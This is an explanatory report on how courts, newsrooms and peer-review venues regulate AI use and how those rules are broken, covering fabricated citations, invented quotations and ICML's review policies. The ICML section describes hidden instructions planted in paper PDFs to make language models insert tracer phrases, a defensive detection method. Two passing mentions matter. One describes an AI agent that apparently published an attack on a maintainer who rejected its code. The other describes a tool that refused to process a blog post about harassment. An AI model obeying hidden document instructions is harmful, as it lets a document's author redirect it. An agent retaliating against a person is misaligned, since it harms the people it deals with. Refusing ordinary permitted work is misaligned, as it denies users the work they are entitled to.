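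Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a simpler proposal by Oliver Roberts, who wants courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a more complete count of sanctions but would still miss fabrications that nobody caught.

### Would a certificate deter anyone?

The Fifth Circuit decided against requiring a certificate in 2024 because it concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. Two years later, its chief judge wrote for the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better" (Elrod, 2026). The lawyer in that case had filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and the court fined her $2,500. The general duty of accuracy had not stopped her, but a certificate might not have either, since the lawyers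 in *Doe* signed certificates and still filed invented quotations.

In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter argues, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown do, that lawyers who already ignore Rule 11 will also ignore a certificate requirement. He would instead require filers to submit a copy of every case they cite. He also treats the growing number of cases as proof that disclosure requirements are failing, but the count cannot establish that. His figure of more than 1,500 American cases is well above the 1,058 that Charlotin listed that month.

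Walter is probably right about reckless lawyers, but the New York committee also has a point about people who don't know that chatbots invent cases. Magistrate Judge Kang said in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* that lawyers keep claiming ignorance to avoid sanctions, and that he sees his order partly as a way to educate them. A certificate could help people who really don't know, if they read it in time, but the Canadian figures suggest that many people never read a court's AI notice or don't act on it.

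The educational argument has also become weaker for lawyers. After the *Mata* case in 2023, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive. By February 2026, Elrod considered ignorance of the risks no excuse.

### What the penalties look like

Some penalties have become severe. In April 2025, a New York magistrate judge found that sanctions usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000. Later, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents a combined $59,500. The largest penalty for an American lawyer in Charlotin's data is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

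Most lawyers caught submitting fabricated citations pay no financial penalty. Vaquill found a penalty in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. Langham (2026), using the same database, counted monetary sanctions in 19% of American cases from 2025 (97 of 524) but only 9% from the first seven months of 2026 (58 of 668), although courts may since have imposed penalties in some of the later cases.

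Fines are a weak incentive to check citations because the chance of having to pay one is small. Suppose one unchecked brief in ten contains a fabrication and courts catch half of those. If 27% of the lawyers who are caught pay the median fine of $3,000, the expected fine for filing an unchecked brief is about $40. These probabilities are illustrative, and a lawyer also risks embarrassment, lost clients and professional discipline. But a careful check can take hours, and the lawyer has to do one for every brief.

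Judges have less leverage over people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose. New York's state courts have not been imposing big fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). That leniency seems fair when someone can't afford a legal database, but fines then do little to deter the group responsible for most of the American cases of fabricated citations.

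Filing rules and lawyers' certificates cover only what lawyers file, not mistakes made in a judge's chambers, so a court needs separate rules for its staff. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders containing AI errors, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised them.

### Breaches and repeat offenders

The penalty for breaking an AI-specific order can be very small. In June 2025 the Federal Court of Canada ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally after two fake citations revealed that he had used AI without declaring it. It was the court's first such penalty. Crampton told Schmitz that the court would not hesitate to impose larger ones or start contempt proceedings. The Western District of North Carolina fined nobody in *Doe* and only warned the lawyer in *Smith*. All three outcomes were milder than the $2,500 fine in *Fletcher*,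 from a court that has no AI rule. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a specific order is unlikely to deter people if the penalties for breaking it are this small.

Pfefferkorn found five lawyers in her sample who were caught more than once. Four had two cases each, and one had four cases in 30 days. These numbers don't necessarily mean that punishment failed, because a lawyer may have filed the second brief before a judge ruled on the first. In a clearer case, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026 who, after being told that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again and then cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence.

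Courts can do more than fine lawyers who file fabricated citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. This requirement adds paperwork only for a firm whose checking has already failed.

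## What do newsrooms require, and how have their rules been broken?

Each news organisation writes its own rules on AI, decides how to punish staff who break them, and may tell readers about a breach only in a short editor's note. The large organisations broadly agree that a journalist must check AI output before publication, but they disagree about how much of an article AI may produce. Some hold freelancers to stricter rules than staff.

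### What the policies require

In 2023 the Associated Press, an American news agency, told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as "unvetted source material". This gives reporters a familiar procedure, since they already know not to publish a claim from an unvetted source until they have confirmed it elsewhere. AP let its journalists experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content.

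AP has since allowed more uses. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes trials that included translating AP's English stories into Spanish, with a translation staff member editing the copy before customers received it. A revision reported in July 2026 lets journalists use AI for early research, transcription, document summaries and headlines, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). A journalist must review all of the output. "Review" is vaguer than the 2023 wording, because someone can review a summary for style without opening the document it summarises. However, AP also maintains that AI cannot replace source verification or fact-checking.

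The New York Times has separate rules for staff and freelancers. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that staff may use AI to summarise articles, brainstorm and develop news quizzes, but not to draft or significantly revise an article. Freelancers may not use it to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase your writing", according to the rules quoted in Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The Times can approve and supervise the tools its staff use, but it can't see which tools freelancers use at home, so it depends on them to obey the ban or admit that they broke it.

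Independent producers that want to use AI must discuss it with the BBC during commissioning, and a senior editorial figure must be accountable for its use, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. The BBC also requires human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI.

Some newsrooms ban AI-written articles. A.V. Club's *AI Policy* forbids them for both staff and contributors and commits to human editors reviewing what people write. The head of editorial standards at Bloomberg News said in an interview for the Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that Bloomberg journalists may not use AI to write or edit a story from scratch, and that nothing may be published without human oversight. She added that every journalist is responsible for every word they publish.

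Many smaller newsrooms start from a model policy. The Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, expanded its guidelines in June 2025, partly because newsrooms had asked what obligations chatbot builders have (Poynter, 2025). Its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* makes journalists responsible for everything the newsroom publishes, but it also allows AI content, such as chatbot responses, to be "published without prior human review". In those cases, the newsroom promises clear safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring. Editors must, however, review every AI-generated visual.

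Reviewing a popular chatbot's answers in advance would be impractical. The former AI director of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet told CJR that the paper's chatbot has answered seven or eight million questions. Checking seven million answers at one minute each would take about 117,000 hours. He took the lack of emails from readers as a sign that people were simply using the chatbot, but readers who get a plausible wrong answer have no reason to write in. To know how accurate their chatbots are, newsrooms need to check a sample of the answers.

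Neither Poynter's template nor the A.V. Club's policy has a separate rule about quotations. Several of the worst failures of 2026 involved quotations that AI had invented or reworded in articles that people had otherwise written.

### The *Ars Technica* quotations

*Ars Technica*, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, already had a written rule prohibiting AI-generated material unless the site clearly labelled it and presented it as a demonstration, according to its *Editor's Note* (2026).

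In February 2026 Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at Ars Technica, was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh had rejected code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. Edwards wanted to add material from Shambaugh's blog to an existing draft. In a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he was ill in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to extract passages word for word.

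The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He then put the paraphrased sentences into the article as direct quotations without checking them against the blog.

The story appeared on Friday 13 February under the names of Edwards and Kyle Orland, who Edwards said had no part in the error. It is unclear whether an editor compared the quotations with the blog post, but searching the post for each one would have shown that they were fabricated. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cites one, a remark about "the boundary between human intent and machine output" that Shambaugh never wrote.

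Shambaugh discovered the problem himself, and wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that *Ars* had not contacted him before publication. He guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because it couldn't read his site, which blocks AI programs. If Edwards's account is right, ChatGPT had the full text and still returned sentences that weren't in it, which is more worrying for reporters.

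*Ars* withdrew the article the same day. On Sunday its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction note and apologised to Shambaugh. He said a review of recent work had found no further problems. By 28 February the site had changed Edwards's biography to the past tense, and Harrison Dupré confirmed that *Ars* had dismissed him.

Edwards and Fisher seem to have understood the rule differently. Edwards wrote that people had written the article and that the site had always respected its ban on AI-generated articles. Fisher treated the false quotations as AI-generated material, which the rule prohibited. A reporter who thinks of such a rule as a ban on chatbot-written stories may not think of it while collecting quotations.

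*Ars* has since closed that gap. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes, quotes the new guidelines, under which reporters may no longer use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise material" that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. This rule is easier to follow than a general instruction to check, because it removes the step that introduced the false quotations. But it also rules out a use of AI that could save time, and *Ars* still has to trust reporters to obey it.

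### When summaries become quotations

Peter Vandermeersch made a similar mistake repeatedly. He had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and run the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the company's fellow for journalism and society. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini to summarise reports for his newsletter about journalism, then wrote from the summaries. Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts.

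Vandermeersch said that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, but that explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. One post attributed invented quotations to eight people as if they had appeared in an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the eight, reports that none of them appeared in that issue, so it contained no statements of theirs to paraphrase. He had also noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his articles in late 2025 but left them uncorrected. Mediahuis suspended him after *NRC* exposed the rest.

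His case suggests that experience with AI is not enough to prevent such mistakes. His job included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms, and Edwards covered AI for a living. Both knew that language models invent things, but neither opened the original text to check the output.

The New York Times made the same kind of error in a news story in April 2026. Its Canada bureau chief quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. Poilievre had not used the word. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper corrected the story on 1 May, more than two weeks after publication, and its editors wrote that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned".

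Later that month, the Times reminded freelancers of its ban on AI. When Futurism asked whether recent scandals had prompted the reminder, the paper replied that it regularly updates its guidance and wanted to be clear about its policies. The Poilievre error was made by a staff journalist, who was covered by separate rules, so a reminder to freelancers could not have prevented it.

At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, an AI tool was meant to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article. Nobody had given it the article, so it made up the results. The paper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its rules already banned AI from writing articles and required a journalist to process anything an AI tool produced. The editor-in-chief said both rules had clearly been broken.

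Some people check AI output and still miss invented quotations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found false statements attributed to it on the technology site WinBuzzer. The site's editor told EFF that he had been double-checking every citation, "but obviously not to the required level". He had already noticed that his tools tended to invent quotations from EFF.

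### Contributors who never saw the rule

In March 2026, the Australian news site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political adviser. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, had complained on LinkedIn that AI seemed to have written much of one of them. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve her phrasing. Crikey's guidelines prohibited this, but the site had not sent them to her before she submitted the article. Its editor promised to be clearer with new contributors and to find better ways to catch such problems before publication.

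Nobody appears to have found a false statement in Tarnawsky's articles. Accurate work can still break a ban, so the number of breaches at a newsroom with a strict ban is a poor measure of how many errors it publishes. Other papers have treated similar conduct differently. The Financial Times kept a column online after learning that a Harvard professor had used AI to condense his draft, but added a note that his use of AI broke its code. The Sydney Morning Herald deleted an article that an academic had written with AI from 40,000 words of her own material. When the investor Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI on a column for The Wall Street Journal, its opinion editor defended the piece as his "genuine opinion".

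In other cases AI did damage the work. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, used an AI tool on his draft of a book review for The New York Times, and it inserted language from a review of the same book in The Guardian. A reader spotted the overlap, and the Times stopped working with him. To catch the copying, an editor would have needed to compare the draft with other reviews or run a plagiarism check, because checking its facts would not have exposed it.

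Newsrooms can also add rules without anyone checking the work. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had compiled it with AI for King Features, a syndication company that prohibited its freelancers from using AI to create content. The Sun-Times ran the supplement containing the list without having its own editors review it. The paper has since required outside material to meet its editorial standards. Wired published a fabricated story by "Margaux Blanchard", then explained that first-time contributors should generally get a fact-check and an edit by a senior editor, but that story had received neither in full.

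### Bylines without a reviewer

Readers take a newspaper byline partly as a sign that the named person stands behind the text. In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for The Plain Dealer in Ohio, discovered that its website, Cleveland.com, had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it". The site said it had added her name by mistake, and it changed the byline to its Express Desk. That desk uses AI tools, and its biography says staff review and edit the results.

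Staff may well have reviewed this story, but Durbin had not. If an editor or a publishing system can add a byline without asking the reporter, the byline doesn't show that the reporter has seen the article. A second byline doesn't help if each author assumes the other has checked the quotations. After the *Ars* retraction, Orland wrote that he always followed the publication's AI rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published".

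Publishers' statements that editors reviewed AI output can be equally unreliable. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, had credited articles to journalists who did not exist. The publisher replaced the false names and added a notice that AI had generated the content and that the editorial team had "subsequently reviewed and edited" it. But an executive told VRT that the company was testing articles made entirely by AI that had "not been editorially reviewed", which contradicts the notice if both statements refer to the same articles.

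Sometimes the published text suggests that nobody read it closely. The Telegraph ran a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping with a paragraph offering "two additional subheads", and the website Space Daily opened an article with a chatbot's announcement that it was ready to start writing. Leftover chatbot text like this is easier to spot than an invented quotation, so an editor who misses it has probably missed less obvious errors too.

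### Who found the errors

Outsiders exposed most of these breaches. Shambaugh and the Electronic Frontier Foundation found words falsely attributed to them, a reader recognised the copied book review, and Walsh complained about Crikey. The Times has not said how it learned of the Poilievre error.

Editors catch some bad copy, though often because something about the writer looks wrong. The Mississippi Free Press had already published a fake columnist's piece when it noticed, in April 2026, that the name on an invoice didn't match the byline. Its opinion editor then pulled three upcoming columns with similar signs. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue in 2025 after its editors challenged writers about their sources and received false phone numbers and addresses. It now vets new writers and fact-checks their drafts earlier.

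The public record makes editors look worse than they are, because errors caught before publication rarely become news. Like the database of court cases, the public record misses errors that nobody noticed. People tend to notice when they are quoted as saying something they never said, but there may be nobody to complain about a wrong date in an AI summary. Programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text can reveal undisclosed use, but they can't show whether anyone checked the facts.

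In two cases, someone checked a whole body of work, so it is possible to calculate an error rate. By Van den Bos's count, 28% of Vandermeersch's posts contained false quotations. The technology site CNET audited all 77 financial explainers that it had drafted with AI in late 2022 and early 2023, and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Editors had written the outlines and edited every draft before publication, so all 77 had nominally been reviewed. Most of the corrections were minor, such as transposed numbers or vague wording, and the AI is now several years old. Still, the audit began only after someone had pointed out errors in one story.

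Newsrooms know even less about how many journalists follow their rules. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* found that some newsrooms have no formal policy or oversight, often for lack of resources, while their journalists use tools such as ChatGPT anyway. The most common measure of success with AI it found was efficiency, with 42% reporting time saved. Skipping checks can make that figure look better. The news agency Reuters requires everyone to take refreshed AI training each year, so they at least hear the rules. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that he doubted anyone looked at his company's policy. He relies on the company's editorial culture instead.

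### The European Union's exemption for reviewed text

In the European Union, human review can also remove a legal duty to tell readers about AI. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. The Act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026.

The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most newspapers already accept responsibility for what they publish, so for them the exemption depends mainly on the review. Because a company can hold the responsibility, no individual editor has to put their name to the article.

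There is a good argument for the exemption, since a label may make readers distrust a report even after an editor has checked every fact. But the article doesn't define human review or specify what the reviewer must check the text against.

In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box about an author that contained false claims about his prizes and books. The paper's procedures had always required human control and approval, but nobody had properly checked this box. Under Article 50(4), having such a policy should not be enough, because the exemption depends on whether the published text went through review. Chatbot answers that nobody reads in advance would also fail this condition, if they count as published text at all.

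The exemption gives publishers a reason to record a review even when they did little checking, because unreviewed text needs a label that some readers may dislike. Regulators cannot tell from the finished article how much checking the publisher did. They would need evidence of who reviewed it and what that person did, and a byline like the one on Durbin's story would not provide that.

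## What may authors and peer reviewers do with AI, and how many break the rules?

Scientific journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a submitted paper and advise the organisers whether to accept it. In a desk rejection, the organisers reject a paper regardless of its reviews, usually for breaking a rule. Authors can use AI to write papers, and reviewers can use it to write reviews. In computer science, conferences publish full papers and are often as prestigious as journals. One large computer science conference has measured how many reviewers broke its AI rules. No court or newsroom appears to have measured how many people break its AI rules.

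### Rules for authors

Most leading journals let authors use AI if they report it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy on AI text. Nearly 800 more required disclosure by that October. *Science*, for example, allows AI help with writing if authors declare it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the papers of many computing conferences, requires authors to fully disclose AI-created content and forbids them to list a program as an author (policy quoted in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026).

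The ban on AI authors is about accountability. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, explained in January 2023 that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to the site's terms (announcement reprinted by UKSG, 2023). A paper's human authors must report any significant use of AI, and by signing, each takes full responsibility for the contents (Research and Innovation Portsmouth, *ChatGPT continues to make headlines*, 2023).

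In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they never checked the output of a large language model (LLM), according to a section chair quoted by FlowingData (2026). The evidence might be a reference to a non-existent paper, or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment, CERN Courier (2026) reports. After the ban, some authors may post only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until they have posted three such papers.

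arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through readers' complaints. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. It also catches only mistakes that no attentive person would make. A wrong number that AI supplied looks the same as a wrong number that a tired author typed.

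The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) told authors for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form, and made them responsible for verifying any research contribution the model made. ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section in the paper. Its template has authors state that they reviewed all AI-assisted work and explain how, for example by saying that two authors tested the code. The Association for Computational Linguistics expects authors to confirm manually that every cited source exists and is relevant.

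### Rules for reviewers

Reviewers see unpublished work, so some conferences forbid AI in order to keep it confidential. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for a computer architecture conference, warn that even pasting a draft review into a chatbot can reveal a paper's contents. Other venues allow limited use. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared the policies in force in 2025 and 2026 and found four approaches:

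- CVPR and ECCV, two computer vision conferences, banned language models from reviewing.
- ACM conferences and the journals *Nature* and *PNAS* let reviewers use them to correct or clarify their language.
- NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also let reviewers use them to understand concepts, and ACL's review system allowed tools that help check proofs.
- ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, ruled out no particular kind of help, but reviewers had to disclose it and answer for the result.

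Few of these rules mention checking AI output, but *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, requires reviewers to "independently verify AI-generated analysis on which they rely".

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with AI to also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. The organisers can compare the original assessment with the final review, and they treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. The policy suggests that reviewers avoid this extra work by submitting their original text.

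### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave reviewers one of two policies in 2026. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest points for the review or write a draft.

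ICML had banned AI from reviewing altogether the year before. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report that about 40% of the past reviewers they surveyed strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. The organisers therefore let authors insist on Policy A, the ban, for their papers and asked reviewers which policy they wanted. They assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or accepted either policy, except for 486 recruited late, who all had to follow it. The breaches are harder to excuse because almost everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

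To enforce Policy A, the organisers hid instructions in the papers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. Hidden text in the PDF instructed any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases could appear in the submitted review. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only noticed the instructions and mentioned them.

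The organisers found 795 violating reviews by 506 reviewers. They described this as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under Policy B, which allowed some AI use. Policy A covered roughly 53,000 reviews, according to Kim and colleagues, so the violation rate under that policy was about 1.5%. About 11,000 reviewers, or 63% of the total, worked under Policy A, and between 4% and 5% of them were caught.

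ICML removed all 795 reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, so ICML deleted their other reviews too and dropped them from the reviewer pool. It gave the heaviest penalty to "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other papers in return for having their own considered. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of these reviewers had broken Policy A. Their co-authors lost the papers too, even if they knew nothing about the reviews. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that this could happen.

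### How reliable is the count?

A false accusation is very unlikely, because an honest reviewer cannot know which two phrases the organisers chose. Suppose someone's own review happens to contain eight phrases from the list. The chance that these include both phrases drawn for that paper is about one in 516 million. Even across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match is only about one in 10,000. Eight is an illustrative number, but the organisers also put the risk of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at one in 10,000. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, who developed the method, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) that it requires no assumptions about how people write reviews.

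But the method misses many violations, so 1.5% is a minimum. Reviewers knew about the hidden text for almost the whole review period and could remove it. They could also reword the chatbot's answer, or ask it questions and write the review themselves. Some models did not follow the hidden instructions, although most followed them more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. Adjusting for an 80% success rate would raise the rate only to 1.9%, and the other ways of avoiding detection probably hid more violations.

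Kim and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, used two other measures. They surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference had made its decisions, and they ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
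| Surveyed reviewers who reported using a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a use their policy banned | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written (reviewers assigned at random) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The 22.5% is 165 of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under Policy A. The survey excluded known violators, so none of the 165 had been caught, and they are in addition to the 506. This suggests that the hidden phrases missed most of the people who broke the ban. But only about 7% of those eligible responded, and reviewers who had won a top award were overrepresented, so the true share could be higher or lower.

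Pangram's 51.8% can't be read as a violation rate, because the program can mistake a person's writing for AI text and a permitted grammar checker may leave similar traces. The difference between the two policies is more trustworthy, since the organisers assigned these reviewers at random and Pangram's mistakes should affect both groups about equally. It suggests the ban cut the share of reviews with signs of AI by about 13 percentage points. Many people seem to have obeyed the ban. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7% mentioned the policy.

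Policy B was harder to follow because it allowed AI for some tasks and banned it for others. Among reviewers under this policy, 24.2% used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft part of the review and 14.8% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, all of which the policy banned. To check technical correctness, which the policy did not clearly address, 40.7% used AI. People who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the rules.

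ICML's instructions to area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, do not permit generative AI "in any form". Many apparently overlooked this rule, as 75 of the 160 area chairs in the survey had used a language model. Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance, so even some of the organisers may have forgotten the rule.

### Did the ban change the reviews?

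ICML also ran a randomised trial to test whether the policy affected decisions. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, it randomly switched 1,686 to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews of the papers that stayed under Policy B were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the difference halved after the researchers adjusted for length.

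A second comparison covered 940 papers that each had reviews from people randomly assigned to different policies. The Policy B reviews were again longer, by 199 characters on average, but scores and quality ratings did not differ.

The trial compared two policies, so what it shows about the effect of AI use depends on how much the ban reduced that use. The average scores in the second comparison differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.07. If the ban reduced AI use by only 13 percentage points, as Pangram suggests, AI could shift an individual score by about half a point without the trial detecting it. If the survey is right and the gap in use was 69 percentage points, the trial rules out a shift much larger than a tenth of a point. Neither comparison counted false statements in the reviews, and neither shows whether reviewers who used AI checked its output.

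### Undisclosed AI in papers

Authors rarely disclose AI use in journal papers. Researchers He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate reached 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimated that by then 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

Their detection method uses patterns in the language to estimate how much AI text a large group of papers contains. It cannot show which individual papers contain AI text, and formulaic technical prose or the writing of non-native English speakers may inflate the estimate. The disclosure count is probably too low, because the researchers looked only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals collect disclosures elsewhere. These errors would have to be very large to explain a 40-to-one gap.

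He and Bu also found that AI text grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. The policies mostly permit AI, so this is weak evidence that they failed, although He and Bu present it as a failure. The low disclosure rate is better evidence that the policies aren't working.

There is a similar gap at *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal that requires authors to disclose AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that a detector flagged 11.2% of the journal's publications as of March 2025, but few disclosed AI use. Before generative AI became common, the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2% of papers each month, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate. It also missed many papers, flagging only 40% of those that disclosed AI use, though some of the others may have contained too little AI text to count.

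Disclosure is far more common at ICLR, where the submission form includes a question about it. Mohapatra and Pruthi found a disclosure statement in 64% of the papers submitted for 2026, and in 40% of those accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Computer scientists may be more open about AI than other researchers, but a direct question on a form probably helps. However, the statements contain little about whether authors checked the AI's output. In 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP ones, authors did not declare that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

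Some organisers now reject papers on a detector's evidence. NeurIPS used the AI detector Pangram to enforce its AI policy in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and asked authors for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. The organisers ran several analyses to rule out significant numbers of false positives.

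### Invented references

Non-existent references are better evidence of poor checking, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. ACL found them in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. An automated system flagged suspect citations in the final versions, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. ACL then rejected the papers, which must now go through the normal resubmission process.

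Reviewers had caught many other invented references earlier, and those submissions were rejected. The reviewers apparently missed the ones in these papers, unless the authors added them after review. Peer reviewers judge whether research is sound and new, and few have time to look up every reference, so authors can't count on them to catch what AI invented.

ICLR also ran an automated reference check on its 2026 submissions. The check compared references with bibliographic databases and a web search, and it made many mistakes, such as flagging real references whose foreign titles had been translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged submission before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for all reasons, and it says that invented references partly explain this relatively high number.

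These checks can detect references that don't exist but not real papers cited for claims they don't support, so they undercount bad citations. The lawyers' software searches that courts found inadequate had the same limitation.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Pangram's makers scanned about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated, according to Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. They found signs of AI use in more than half of the reviews, but classified only 1% of the submitted papers as fully AI-generated.

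The 21% may be too high. Kim and colleagues report that Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often labeled a review as AI-written when a person had written it and a language model had polished it. According to a research abstract reproduced by OpenTrain, estimates like Pangram's may overstate violations for this reason, and none of the approaches tested is accurate enough to identify AI use in reviews. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ICLR's reviews, about 760 reviews would be mislabeled. ICLR also allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, so even a correctly classified review didn't necessarily break the rules.

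Some of the reviews were careless. r02b's *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes one reviewer who complained of white space, probably because the model couldn't read the paper's graphics, and another who pasted in the model's answer with its preamble left in. A third insisted that the paper lacked information that was in it.

In November 2025, ICLR announced that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references would face consequences, including the rejection of their own papers. It said it would use detectors only to choose which cases people should examine. ICLR then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, much as they would a very short review. ICLR later said it would exclude people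 repeatedly flagged for low-quality reviews from future reviewing, but it didn't say how many people that was.

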